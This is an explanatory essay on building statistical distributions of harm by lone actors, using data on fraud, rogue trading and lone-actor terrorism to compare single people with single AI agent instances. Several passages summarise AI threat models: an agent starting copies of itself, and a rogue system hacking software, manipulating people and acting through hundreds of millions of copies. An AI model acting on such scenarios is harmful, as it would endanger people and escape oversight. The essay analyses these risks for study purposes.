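# Building a reference class of single-actor damage by time and resources

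## What the distribution describes and why one would build it

A single-actor damage distribution is a statistical estimate of how much harm one person acting alone is likely to do, given their time and resources. It is based on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to supply a base rate for it. Here, those cases are frauds, acts of violence and cyberattacks. An employer could use the distribution to estimate its exposure to a dishonest employee. It is also useful to people who disagree about whether one AI system acting on its own could do about as much harm as one person, or much more.

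The question is how much harm one actor can do with a given amount of time and resources. Past cases can be used to estimate how likely each amount of harm is. They may not include the maximum, which is what the question literally means, because a future case may be larger than any so far.

### The quantity to estimate

The target is an exceedance probability, the chance that an attempt causes at least a given amount of harm x:

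P(harm ≥ x | time window, resource level, attempt)

The bar means "given", and the conditions to its right limit which cases count. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses the same form without the conditions, which is the probability of a value greater than or equal to x. He prefers it to a histogram because it needs no bins, so every case keeps its exact value.

A single actor is one person who decides on, prepares and carries out the act, with a stated rule for how to treat outside help. The time window is how long the actor had, divided into four bands: under a day, a day to a month, a month to a year, and over a year. The resource level is what the actor could use, also in four steps: ordinary means, specialised skill or tools, privileged access, and control of a large system that others built. That makes sixteen combinations, each with its own curve.

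Fraud shows why both conditions matter. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases of occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners described 2,402 such cases from 143 countries and territories. Frauds detected within six months had a median loss of $40,000, and those that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000. The median loss was $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees and $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives, but the owners' and executives' frauds also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months against 8. By these medians, their frauds ran about 2.9 times as long and cost about 3.3 times as much per month, which together account for the 9.5-fold difference in losses. Anyone who compared the two groups without looking at time would attribute the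 whole difference to access.

The last condition, the attempt, is easy to skip over. An attempt is a case in which the actor took concrete steps toward harm, whether the act succeeded, failed or ran into someone who stopped it. Most records start from harm that somebody noticed, so they leave out many of the failures. The two kinds of probability connect like this:

P(harm ≥ x | attempt) = P(some harm | attempt) × P(harm ≥ x | some harm)

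In the fraud survey, a quarter of lone perpetrators caused a loss of $250,000 or more. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all people who try to defraud an employer fail before they cost it anything. The chance that an attempt costs at least $250,000 is then 12.5%, not 25%. Neither figure measures how often people try, so the expected number of large frauds per year is the chance per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts per year.

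### The typical case, the average and the record

People often quote one of three other numbers instead of the curve. One is the typical case, or median, which is the loss at which the exceedance probability is 50%. For the 1,050 frauds by one perpetrator in the ACFE data, it is $55,000. An employer that sets aside the median will have too little in about half of all cases, and will be short by at least $195,000 in a quarter of all cases.

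The average is the area under the curve, the integral of P(harm ≥ x) over all x from zero upward. For the same lone perpetrators it is $696,000, more than twelve times the median and well above what three-quarters of them took. The average is the right number for someone who bears the total cost of many cases, but it describes individual cases poorly.

The record is the largest case found so far. It depends on the number of cases as well as on what each actor could do. If another thousand frauds were added, the record could rise but not fall, even though no individual fraudster had become more dangerous.

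None of this would matter much for human heights. Newman gives the heights of the tallest and shortest adult men on record as 272 and 57 centimetres, a ratio of 4.8. Among lone frauds, the loss at the 75th percentile is 21 times the loss at the 25th, even though that range covers only the middle half of the data. If men's heights followed the fraud figures and the median man were 180 centimetres tall, one man in four would be under 40 centimetres, one in four would be over 8 metres, and the average height would be nearly 23 metres. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) introduces the same idea with a similar thought experiment, about Americans whose heights follow a power law.

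Statisticians call this shape a heavy tail, meaning that very large cases are common enough to dominate the total. The published fraud figures show this. The lowest quarter of lone perpetrators took at most $12,000 each, the next quarter at most $55,000 and the third at most $250,000. Together those three quarters contribute at most about $79,000 to the $696,000 average, so at least 88% of the money went to the top quarter of cases. By contrast, the tallest quarter of men account for only slightly more than a quarter of men's total height. The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly cases become rarer as they get larger, and it has to be estimated by fitting the distribution to the data.

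The real tail may be heavier than in these numbers, because ACFE lowered every loss in the top 2.5% to the value at the 97.5th percentile before computing its averages, to keep very large cases from being identifiable. The way ACFE selected cases also affects the whole curve. It asked each examiner for the single largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which introduces recording bias, the distortion that occurs when larger or more famous cases are more likely to enter the data. It also accepted only cases with a reasonably certain culprit, which excludes undiscovered successes, acts that achieved their aim and that nobody detected or traced to one actor.

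### What counts as one AI agent

Comparing a person with an AI system requires a definition of a single AI system. An AI agent is a model that can take actions through software tools, and the same model may run in thousands of places at once. The natural counterpart to one person is therefore an AI agent instance, which is one continuous run of a model with its own working memory, tools and permissions.

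Two proposals for giving AI agents traceable identities define an instance in much the same way. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) treats it as a creation event, when a system loads for a user, plus the history of interactions that follows. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines it as a running copy of the agent's software and model, with its own state, memory and history. So an instance begins when a person or another program starts the run, and ends when the run stops and its working memory is no longer in use.

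Under both proposals, a copy is a new instance from the moment it splits off. *IDs for AI Systems* also treats the result of merging two instances as a new instance, because the originals could keep running alongside it. Sub-agents that a parent agent starts are separate instances as well, with a recorded link to the parent. The legal question is less settled. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an imagined future agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether they are one agent or seventeen. It also raises the case of an agent whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), instructions and context all change over time until nothing of the original is left.

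The rule for counting actors matters a good deal for a damage distribution. Under the definition above, seventeen instances carrying out one plan are a group, and groups do more harm. In the fraud survey, the median loss was $324,000 with three or more perpetrators, almost six times the median for one. Counting the seventeen as a single actor would mean comparing the damage done by a group with the damage done by individuals.

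### Two opposed uses

One view of AI is that a single instance could do about as much damage as a single person with the same access and the same amount of time. If so, the record of damage done by individual people is a forecast for AI, or at least a rough one. RUSI's commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* comes close to this view. It compares an AI system inside an organisation to a human insider and applies the same basic protections: checks before access is granted, monitoring afterwards, and governance to support both. The comparison covers safeguards, not damage, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to ask what human insiders have done.

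Katja Grace gives a more general reason in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argues that people are powerful mostly because of the society around them and its accumulated knowledge, and only a little because of their own intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. On this view, we should not expect a system somewhat cleverer than a person to match what whole societies achieve. But Grace also thinks AI systems may be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so her argument doesn't guarantee that an instance would stay within the human range.

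Others argue that a single rogue system could do far more than any person. Holden Karnofsky summarises the case in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They describe a system vastly more intelligent than humans that could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people and develop new weapons. Someone who expects this would use the human distribution to show how far such a system would have to exceed anything in the record, not to forecast what it would do.

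Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superhuman ability. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Each copy might fall well within the human distribution, and the threat would come from the copies acting together. A distribution for single actors gives no direct information about that combined threat.

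### The reference class problem

Both uses assume that someone has picked the right set of past cases. Philosophers have long doubted that a right set exists. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, trace the problem to John Venn's work of 1866 and adapt their definition of it from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Alan Hájek. The problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. There is no general way to choose between them from finite data.

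Their example is a man called Alfred at a rodeo where 990 of the 1,000 people present failed to pay. Judged as a member of the crowd, Alfred has a 99% chance of having failed to pay. But he is also a former Boy Scout and a Canadian, and only one in ten of the former scouts and one in three of the Canadians there failed to pay. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo, so narrowing the group to people with both traits leaves no one to compare him with.

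The same problem arises with fraudsters. If a bookkeeper steals alone, works in the accounting department and has been with the firm for eleven years, the ACFE tables have a separate row for each of those facts.

| Class | Cases | Median loss | Loss that one case in four reached | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perpetrator | 1,050 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $696,000 |
| Accounting department | 259 | $164,000 | $600,000 | $1,158,000 |
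| More than ten years' service | 439 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | $2,380,000 |

The median more than triples across the rows, even though the bookkeeper is the same in each. The second and third rows include frauds by groups, which raise the losses, and this is a reason to prefer the first row. But the first row includes new recruits and warehouse staff who never had a bookkeeper's access to the accounts.

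Combining the rows matches the bookkeeper more closely but leaves few cases. If the three traits were independent, the survey would contain about 28 lone perpetrators in accounting with more than ten years' service. Counting only those aged 46 to 50, as the bookkeeper is, would leave about four, far too few to estimate the chance of a rare, very large loss. Roth and Tolbert describe this as a trade-off, because a class that matches the person in every respect is empty and each step away from an exact match involves a choice.

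Suppose two statistical models each make many predictions. Both match the averages in every class anyone has checked, but they disagree about a large share of individual cases. The cases where the first model gives a higher probability than the second form another class. An analyst can check what happened in that class. At least one model will be wrong there, and the analyst can correct it. Repeating this step removes widespread disagreement between the models, but any one individual's probability remains as uncertain as before.

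The remedy needs many cases with known outcomes, which human fraud can provide. But for a single AI instance of a new kind, the choice of reference class has to rest on an argument about what limits the harm. Someone who thinks the limit is access will compare the instance with employees who had the same permissions, while someone who thinks it is intelligence may find no human class that fits.

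## Choosing the cases and measuring their harm

A reference class of people acting alone needs a rule for who counts as alone. Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, in *Research Note*, reviewed 109 sources on lone-actor terrorism and found no common definition. Some researchers accept only attackers who acted entirely by themselves, while others allow one or two companions. Some exclude any case with outside support, while others include people who took orders from an organisation but carried out the attack alone. These choices change the damage figures. It is best to write the rules down before looking at how much harm each case did, because an analyst who already knows the death toll can easily find a reason to include a famous case.

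### The inclusion rules

The first rule is that one person decides to act and is free to call the act off. This excludes couples, small cells and people following orders. Kenyon and colleagues report that Ramón Spaaij and Mark Hamm, who built one of the main American datasets, object to counting acts by two or three people, because these are no longer lone acts and counting them inflates the number of lone attackers. It would also inflate the damage if violence resembles fraud, where losses rise steeply with the number of perpetrators.

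The second rule limits help, and a workable version is that nobody else knowingly contributed to the act. A friend who lends money for the attack breaks this rule, but a shop assistant who sells a kitchen knife or a writer whose book inspired the attacker does not. Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) set a similar limit for a European project in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. They allowed inspiration by others, but no direction and no direct support in planning, preparing or carrying out the attack. They also required positive evidence on every point, so they left out any case where the number of perpetrators was in doubt. This keeps groups out of the data, but it also excludes some lone actors about whom little is known.

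Help comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't record. Kenyon and colleagues describe a proposal by Borum, Fein and Vossekuil to rate each case on three scales: how alone the person was, how much direction they received, and how clear their motive was. If an analyst records these ratings before applying a cutoff, a critic can try a different cutoff and see whether the curve changes.

The third rule is to include attempts as well as successes, counting foiled plots if the person had taken concrete steps but leaving out hoaxes. Police stings are harder to classify, because undercover agents may supply the means or the encouragement. Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, set 15 stings apart from their main analysis because more than one person was involved. Setting them apart seems right for a damage distribution too, because a sting gives little information about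 what the suspect could have done unaided.

This rule also limits which lists an analyst can merge. The main lone-actor datasets include only cases with a political or ideological motive, which is irrelevant to how much damage a person can do. Adding a list of mass shootings with personal motives would fill this gap, but it would also raise the estimated chance of at least four deaths without any new evidence about attempts, because researchers usually define a mass shooting as one that kills at least four people.

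The fourth rule concerns accidents. A damage distribution can include people who knowingly did something forbidden or dangerous, with a label for whether they wanted the harm, and leave out honest mistakes. *Whale Watching on the Trading Floor* (Rafeld, Fritz-Morgenthal and Posch, 2019) similarly separates misconduct from error by whether the person broke the rules on purpose. Requiring that the actor wanted the harm would be too strict, because it would remove most rogue traders, employees who make unauthorised trades with their employer's money in the hope of a profit.

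Honest mistakes can do enormous harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike that grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and did over $5 billion of damage. But to estimate the harm per attempt for such accidents, we would also have to count all the routine updates that went well.

### Four hard cases

In June 2020 Travis Klein, a metals trader at the London branch of Macquarie Bank, began to record fictitious trades to hide his losses. The British financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that he did this for 20 months and that the bank lost about $57.8 million unwinding his positions. Klein made the decisions alone and, if no colleague knew, had no help. But he was trading with the bank's money, and according to the FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures*, the bank already knew about some of the weaknesses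 that let him hide over 400 trades. Rafeld and colleagues argue that no bank trader acts purely alone, because separate offices make, check and settle each trade.

Ruling out insiders because of that argument would remove most of the large financial cases from the distribution. It is better to include them and record their use of the employer's systems under the resource level "privileged access". The curve then shows what one person did with a bank's systems under the controls the bank actually had. A supervisor who knew and kept quiet would make the case a group action. Jérôme Kerviel, whose trades cost Société Générale $6.9 billion, has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing, so his entry should be labeled as disputed.

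Here, a single actor is someone who both decides on an act and carries it out. This excludes a head of state who orders a nuclear strike, who may decide alone but needs other people to carry out the order. Grey and Segerie point out that soldiers can refuse. They also cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of American missiles to be false.

There is also a case for counting a leader who orders a nuclear launch as a single actor. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, describes fake alerts after which the military dismisses and replaces anyone who refused to follow launch protocols. The more reliably the remaining staff obey, the more they resemble parts of a machine that the leader operates. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) takes a similar view and puts the number of individuals who could trigger a global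 nuclear catastrophe at two. Since neither has ever done so, this class has no observed frequency and can support a scenario but not a base rate.

The third hard case is a person using a tool that an organisation built. Grey and Segerie argue that technology increases the harm one person can do. They suggest that someone in the Stone Age might have harmed five people with a rock. A bomb later raised that to 100, and in 1945 one person with a nuclear weapon could harm 250,000. The last increase, 2,500-fold, came from the Manhattan Project and didn't require the person to be any cleverer or stronger. If the harm were divided equally among the project's roughly 100,000 workers, each would account for 2.5 victims.

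Neither figure is a fact about one person's ability. Equal shares treat a physicist and a cook as interchangeable, while the 250,000 credits all the work to whoever used the weapon last. The larger number does have a meaning, but only as a conditional probability:

P(harm ≥ x | person) ≥ P(person gains control of the system) × P(harm ≥ x | control)

Grey and Segerie's figure concerns what could happen once a person has control. It leaves out the chance of getting control, which was practically zero for almost everyone in 1945. A distribution can include such a case at the highest resource level, which is control of a large system that others built, as long as nobody reads that row as a forecast for people who lack the system. The same rule applies to simpler tools. A lorry or a commercial software package is also the work of thousands of people, but the person who misuses it is still a single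 actor.

Finally, suppose a student writes a program that copies itself from computer to computer, intends it to spread slowly, and loses control of it. The student decided alone and had no help. The release was deliberate, although the scale of the damage was not, so the rule on accidents includes this case with a label for unintended scale. The damage reflects the state of the network more than anything about the student, but that is no reason to exclude the case, because Klein's loss reflected the state of Macquarie's controls in the same way. A more serious problem is that experiments that stayed contained rarely leave a record, so the harm per release will look too high. The analyst should fit the curve with and without these cases.

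### Three datasets of lone-actor violence

The largest of the three datasets comes from Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, in HSToday. They collected 923 attacks in 64 countries from open media sources, and two people coded each case independently. They excluded attackers who had no identifiable ideology, took orders from a terrorist organisation, or had formal ties to one. On average, an attack killed 1.018 people and injured 4.402. Only 27.8% of attacks were fatal, and those killed about 3.7 people on average.

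Ellis and colleagues looked for both plots and attacks in 30 European countries. The 120 cases usually cited from their database are people, who came from 98 plots. Of these plots, 79 involved one person, 12 a pair and 7 a trio. Pairs and trios were behind 19% of the plots but made up 36% of the people. An analyst who used one row per person and copied the death toll into each row would count an attack by a trio three times.

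Hamm and Spaaij used the strictest definition of the three and covered only the United States. They exclude couples, such as the San Bernardino attackers of 2015. Their 2015 report has 98 cases, or 83 without stings. *Lone Wolf Attacks Are Becoming More Common — And More Deadly* (Worth, 2016) reports that their count had reached 124 by 2016, but about 30 of those cases were stings, hoaxes or plots that the authorities foiled.

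| Dataset | Coverage | Companions | Size | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cengiz and Karademir | 64 countries, 2010–2024 | None | 923 attacks | 1.02 per attack |
| Ellis and colleagues | 30 European countries, 2000–2014 | Up to two | 98 plots, 72 of them launched | 1.99 per plot |
| Hamm and Spaaij, without stings | United States, 1940–2013 | None | 83 people, 216 attacks | 0.71 per attack, 1.84 per person |

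The averages in the last column aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that European lone actors are twice as deadly as the world average. About half of the attacks in the global dataset took place in Israel and Palestine, so its average depends heavily on one conflict. Anders Breivik killed 77 of the 195 people who died in the European plots, and without him the European average falls from 1.99 to 1.22. The global average is also per attack, while the European one is per plot. Dividing the European deaths by launched attacks gives 2.7, which is fairer to compare with the global figure but wrong for predicting the harm from an attempt.

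In the American data, whether deaths rose or fell over time depends on whether the unit is an attack or a person. From 1940 to 2000, 38 people carried out 171 attacks and killed 98 people. From 2001 to 2013, 45 people carried out 45 attacks and killed 55. Deaths per attack roughly doubled, from 0.57 to 1.22, while deaths per attacker fell by half, from 2.6 to 1.2. The earlier period included repeat attackers such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who carried out 16 bombings over 17 years.

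The natural unit for measuring what one actor can do is the person's whole campaign. Ellis and colleagues use this unit, recording Breivik's bombing in Oslo and his shootings on the island of Utøya as one entry. Sub-entries for the separate attacks are also useful, because the total harm from a 17-year campaign is a poor guide to what someone could do in a week.

None of the three is large enough to settle the question of extreme cases. Before 2016, the deadliest person in the American data was Joseph Paul Franklin, who killed 18 people in four years. That year, Omar Mateen killed 49 people in one night in Orlando, about a third as many as the 83 earlier attackers had killed in total over 74 years.

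### Large losses by single traders

Violence datasets contain few people with privileged access, so financial cases have to fill that part of the table. Rafeld and colleagues list 14 rogue-trading cases from 1982 to 2011 that they attribute to one trader each, and group cases of collusion separately. The 14 losses range from $80 million at the brokerage Kidder Peabody to Kerviel's $6.9 billion. They total $24.4 billion, with a median of about $0.8 billion and an average of $1.7 billion. The two largest account for 55% of the total.

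The sample of fourteen cases is small and selective. Klein's $57.8 million would have been too small to rank among them, and many banks have presumably absorbed smaller losses without publicity. Bowe and Jobome (2001), in *Regulating securities fraud*, assembled a larger sample of 37 unauthorised-trading frauds from eight countries and concluded that internal controls are the main defence against severe losses. If they are right, the size of these losses depends at least as much on the employer as on the trader, and the coding should include controls.

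Some famous trading disasters do not belong on such a list. O'Reilly's *Idiosyncratic Financial Events*, an extract from a textbook on financial risk, attributes many of them to legitimate trading that went wrong. Whether a case belongs matters most when the loss is large. The second-largest loss on Rafeld and colleagues' list is $6.6 billion at the hedge fund Amaranth Advisors. If a reviewer decided that the fund had authorised the trades and removed the case, the average loss would fall by about a fifth.

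### Deaths, money and people affected

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare across countries and decades, but analysts still need rules for counting them. In October 2025 a man attacked a synagogue in Manchester and killed one worshipper, and police accidentally shot another person dead. An analyst has to decide whether the attacker's total is one or two. Counting deaths caused by the response seems reasonable, because the attack led to them, as long as the same rule applies to every case. The attacker's own death should not count. More than a third of attackers died in Cengiz and Karademir's data, so including them would substantially raise an average of about one death.

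A count of deaths alone also records a zero for most attacks, including some that wounded dozens of people. Cengiz and Karademir deal with this through a severity score in which about 20 wounded people equal one death:

severity ≈ deaths + wounded / 20

With their averages, this gives 1.018 + 4.402/20, or about 1.24 per attack. The weight is a judgment about how much worse death is than injury, and it can change the order of cases. Franklin killed 18 people and wounded five. Eric Rudolph, who bombed the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, killed three and wounded 117, by Worth's count. If 20 wounded count as one death, Franklin scores 18.3 and Rudolph 8.9. If five wounded count as one death, Rudolph scores higher, at 26.4 against 19. Their scores are equal at about seven and a half wounded per death. The score also counts a broken finger the same as a lost leg, unless someone has recorded how serious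 the injuries were.

Dollar losses are less precise than they look. Rafeld and colleagues converted foreign losses to dollars at the exchange rates of the year of detection, but a dollar in 1982 bought more than twice as much as a dollar in 2011. The loss also depends on how the victim responds. Société Générale lost its money while closing Kerviel's positions over three days in a falling market, and he blamed the loss on the bank's haste. A trading loss is also partly a transfer, since whoever took the other side of the trades gained. The loss to society may therefore be much smaller than the loss to the bank, so the column should be called "loss to the victim".

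Indirect losses are even harder to measure. Nick Leeson's $1.3 billion of losses bankrupted Barings Bank, and employees lost their jobs and investors their savings. In the CrowdStrike failure, nearly all the damage was indirect. If one case includes lost business and another only stolen money, the difference between them may reflect the accounting more than the actors. Direct and indirect losses can go in separate columns, with the same cutoff for every case, perhaps a year after discovery. Fines need their own column. Macquarie's £13 million fine was for the bank's failings and was not part of what Klein took from it.

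The number of people affected is a useful measure for a data breach or a power cut, where few people die and the costs are hard to trace. But the number depends on the threshold for being affected, and a simple count treats a passenger with a cancelled flight the same as a murder victim. Grey and Segerie's figure of 250,000 is for people "harmed", which can include both the dead and the lightly injured.

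Putting everything on one scale requires an exchange rate between lives and money. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that is the value of a statistical life. At that rate, Breivik's 77 killings come to $770 million, which is more than seven of the 14 trading losses and less than the other seven. At $5 million per life, the killings would exceed five of the losses, and at $20 million, ten. The method was designed for decisions about things like road safety, where the risk to each person is tiny, and not for comparing a massacre with a trading loss.

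The exchange rate affects the tail as well. The density of large cases falls roughly as x to the power −α, so the exceedance probability falls as x to the power −(α − 1). Multiplying every harm by a constant k then gives, for large x:

P(kX ≥ x) ≈ k^(α − 1) × P(X ≥ x)

Doubling the dollar value assigned to a life leaves the exponent α unchanged but makes a violent attack more likely to pass a given dollar threshold. If α is 2.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the attack becomes 2.8 times as likely. In a pooled distribution, the value assigned to a life would determine how many of the largest cases are killings and how many are frauds.

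Separate distributions for deaths, financial losses and people affected avoid this problem. They also limit each denominator to attempts at that kind of harm. An attempted stabbing that kills nobody belongs in the deaths distribution as a zero, but an embezzlement does not, because the embezzler wasn't trying to kill anyone. Adding thousands of frauds as zeros would make violence look much less deadly than it is. A case that causes two kinds of harm can appear in both distributions.

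Keeping the three measures separate leaves fewer cases for each curve. Three measures across sixteen combinations of time and resources make 48 curves, and many will have no data. Someone who needs a single figure, such as an insurer setting a premium, can convert the measures to one unit at the end and publish the result at several exchange rates.

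## Recording how long each actor had and what they had to work with

Each case needs a time window and a resource level before it can go into one of the sixteen combinations, and assigning either one takes judgment. The same person may have had twenty minutes or two years, depending on when the count starts, and researchers start it at different points.

### Four meanings of "time"

A person forms the intention to do harm, plans it, makes practical preparations and then acts, and the damage may continue after the act. The same case can fit all four time windows, depending on which stage is counted from. Suppose a man decides to take revenge on a former employer two years before he attacks the office. He settles on a date and place ten weeks before the attack and buys what he needs five days before it. The attack lasts twenty minutes. His time is over a year counted from the intention, between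 a month and a year from the planning, between a day and a month from the preparation, and under a day if only the act is counted.

Existing data mix these meanings. ACFE's fraud survey measures the duration of the act, from the first theft to its detection, while studies of violence mostly measure the time before the act. A single "time" column would therefore compare months of stealing with weeks of preparation.

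For a damage distribution, calendar time should start with practical preparation, because that is also when an attempt begins, and it can end with the actor's last contribution. For an attack that is over in minutes, this is the number of days from the start of preparation to the attack. A fraudster who keeps stealing for a year is still working on the fraud, so that year counts too. If someone releases a program that spreads by itself for weeks, those weeks belong in a separate column for how long the damage lasted.

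Calendar time is a poor measure of effort. Active hours are the hours a person spent working on the act. Someone who works on it for two hours on each of 20 days, spread over four months, puts in 40 active hours out of about 2,900 calendar hours.

In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues dated the preparatory acts behind 272 terrorism incidents in the United States from 1980 to 2016, by groups as well as individuals. The median planning cycle was 108 days and the longest was 2,438, but 44% of the preparatory acts came in the last month before the incident and two-thirds in the last ninety days. The study counts acts rather than hours, and court records miss a good deal, but long plots probably contain long idle stretches. The entry for active hours will often be a wide range or blank. Active hours are still worth recording, because any conversion of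 human preparation into task time for an AI agent has to start from them.

### How long attackers prepared

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) examined 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. The study began with the FBI's list of 160 incidents and kept those with police files detailed enough to answer 104 questions about the shooter. Two researchers coded each file independently, a third also read it, and they then met to settle their differences. They answered a question only when the file contained evidence for the answer.

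In this study, planning covers the decision to attack, the choice of target and practical matters such as transport. Preparation covers only obtaining the means. Among shooters whose timing could be established, 77% planned for a week or more and 46% prepared for a week or more. The researchers could date the planning of only 34 of the 63 shooters, which leaves 29 (46%) unknown. Twenty-one shooters prepared for a week or more, which implies that preparation time was unknown for about 17 of the 63, or 27%.

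The share of actors who planned for at least a week could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the actors whose planning time is unknown did, to 87%, if all of them did. For preparation, the range is 33% to 60%. The true share for planning is probably below 77%, because long planning leaves more journals and conversations for investigators to find, although a careful planner may also leave fewer traces.

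The study also excludes attacks that looked like spontaneous reactions, such as fights that escalated. Only four of the 63 shooters spent less than 24 hours planning and preparing. WaterISAC's *FBI Report*, a summary from a security network for American water utilities, covers all 34 incidents the FBI counted in 2025. Nearly 68% of those involved planning and preparation. Some of the others presumably took less than a day, a range the 63 earlier cases barely cover.

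Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) report longer periods in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*. They coded 198 variables for 55 lone actors in Europe and North America, mostly from public sources, with police files for five Dutch cases. One author did all the coding. Most elements of planning and preparation began months before the attack or arrest, and some began years before.

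The difference from the FBI study is partly due to definitions, since Schuurman and colleagues count raising money and seeking outside support as preparation. The way they chose cases may also contribute. They ranked an existing list of 119 lone actors by how much information was available on planning and preparation and selected those with the most, and longer preparation tends to leave more information.

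Schuurman and colleagues found that 62% of the 55 lone actors had contacts with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 29% had help with preparation. The rule against knowing help might therefore exclude up to 16 of the 55.

Their sources often gave only a rough starting period, such as "between 6 and 12 months" before the event. In such cases they used the earliest likely date, here 12 months before. If the true starting points are spread evenly over that range, the average is nine months, and the rule overstates it by a third. Adding cases does not reduce the overstatement, because every error is in the same direction. The rule can also move a case into a different window. A preparation that began between 9 and 15 months before an attack is recorded as 15 months and goes into the window of over a year, although it is just as likely to belong in the one below.

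Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman (2017), in *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists*, used 33 of the same cases to compare two types of attacker. The 23 they call autonomous were well integrated in radical circles, while the 10 they call volatile were erratic and stayed on the fringes. These are the average starting points, in months before the attack or arrest:

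| Start of | Autonomous | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | 30 | 16 |
| Planning | 10 | 4 |
| Preparation | 48 | 4 |

Counting from the start of planning puts the average for both types between a month and a year, and counting from the intention puts both over a year. Counting from preparation puts the two averages in different windows. An analyst could therefore use the same 33 people to find that the two types had similar or very different amounts of time, depending on the starting point.

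The autonomous group also appears, on average, to have started preparing a year and a half before intending to attack. This may be because dates were often missing, so the averages for different stages are based on different people. It may also be because some of them had acquired weapons and military training before they thought of an attack.

### Plots that end early and starts that nobody saw

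The authorities arrested about a quarter of Schuurman and colleagues' 55 lone actors before they could attack. We don't know how long these actors would have spent preparing, only that it would have been at least as long as the time observed before their arrest. Statisticians call such durations censored.

When an arrest prevents an attack, Schuurman and colleagues count back from the arrest, while Smith and colleagues count back from the planned date of the attack. Suppose police arrest a woman on day 20 of preparing an attack planned for day 200. She counts as a failure in the day-to-month window if we measure to the arrest, but in the month-to-year window if we measure to the planned date.

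If analysts always use the arrest date, they will count failures from long plots in the short windows instead of the long ones. This makes short preparation look less dangerous than it is and long preparation look more dangerous. The effect could be large, because 42% of the 550 incidents that Smith and colleagues classified had failed or been foiled. The planned date is better when there is good evidence for it, but some suspects never set one, and in other cases an undercover officer may have suggested it.

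The start date of a plot can also be missing. Silver and colleagues found some evidence of planning in every case but often could not tell when it began, because planning can happen entirely in a person's head. The first purchase, search or conversation gives only a minimum for the planning time. This is another reason to measure from the start of practical preparation, which they could date for more of the shooters.

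Censored cases still contain information. In a hypothetical set of ten plots, police stop two on day 10, four lead to an attack between day 11 and day 30, and four take longer. Treating the arrests as natural endings implies that 40% of the plots lasted more than a month, but the figure is 50% if the two stopped plots would have gone the way of the other eight. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with unfinished durations, is built on this basic idea.

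That calculation assumes that the police are equally likely to stop short and long plots. But Lindekilde and colleagues point out that longer preparation gives the authorities more time to discover a plot. Slow, elaborate plots may also leave more evidence early on. If both stopped plots would have lasted more than a month, the share rises to 60%.

### Recording ranges instead of single dates

Most of these problems become manageable if the coder writes down an earliest and a latest possible date for each stage. The length of a preparation is then a range:

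shortest = earliest end − latest start

longest = latest end − earliest start

A range of 6 to 12 months fits into one time window, so the uncertainty doesn't affect where the case is counted. A range of 9 to 15 months falls half on each side of the one-year boundary, so the case can count as half a case in each window. To avoid splitting cases, an analyst can place every case by its shortest possible length, then by its longest, and check whether the damage curves change.

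Ranges also work when fitting a curve to the durations themselves. Let F(t) be the chance that a preparation lasts at most t days. The best-fitting curve is the one that makes the observed cases most probable. A case with a range from L to U contributes the probability F(U) − F(L), and a plot police stopped on day c contributes 1 − F(c).

Recording the length in days also avoids relying on published categories, which don't match the table's time windows. The FBI study's percentages can't go straight into the table because its one-week cutoff falls inside the window from a day to a month. The percentages from Smith and colleagues can't either, because the most common of their four planning-cycle groups among single actors, 21 to 95 days, crosses the one-month boundary.

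### The four resource levels

A coder can more easily assign one level to an actor's overall resources after recording each resource separately. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) takes a similar approach to ranking attackers by capability, ignoring motive. Its scheme, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, rates intensity, stealth, time, technical personnel, knowledge and access separately before giving an attacker an overall level. It treats funding, physical assets and technology as extra factors that multiply what an attacker can do.

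Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) describes the top level as having years to decades of time, hundreds of technical staff, and high ratings for everything else. A damage distribution can use these separate ratings, but the resource level has to exclude time because the distribution conditions on time separately.

Five entries are enough to record a single actor's resources: money, skill, tools, access and infrastructure that others built. The level is the highest in this table whose test the actor meets.

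| Resource level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means | Most adults in that country could obtain it | A car or a laptop |
| Specialised skill or tools | It takes training or equipment that most adults lack | A trained chemist |
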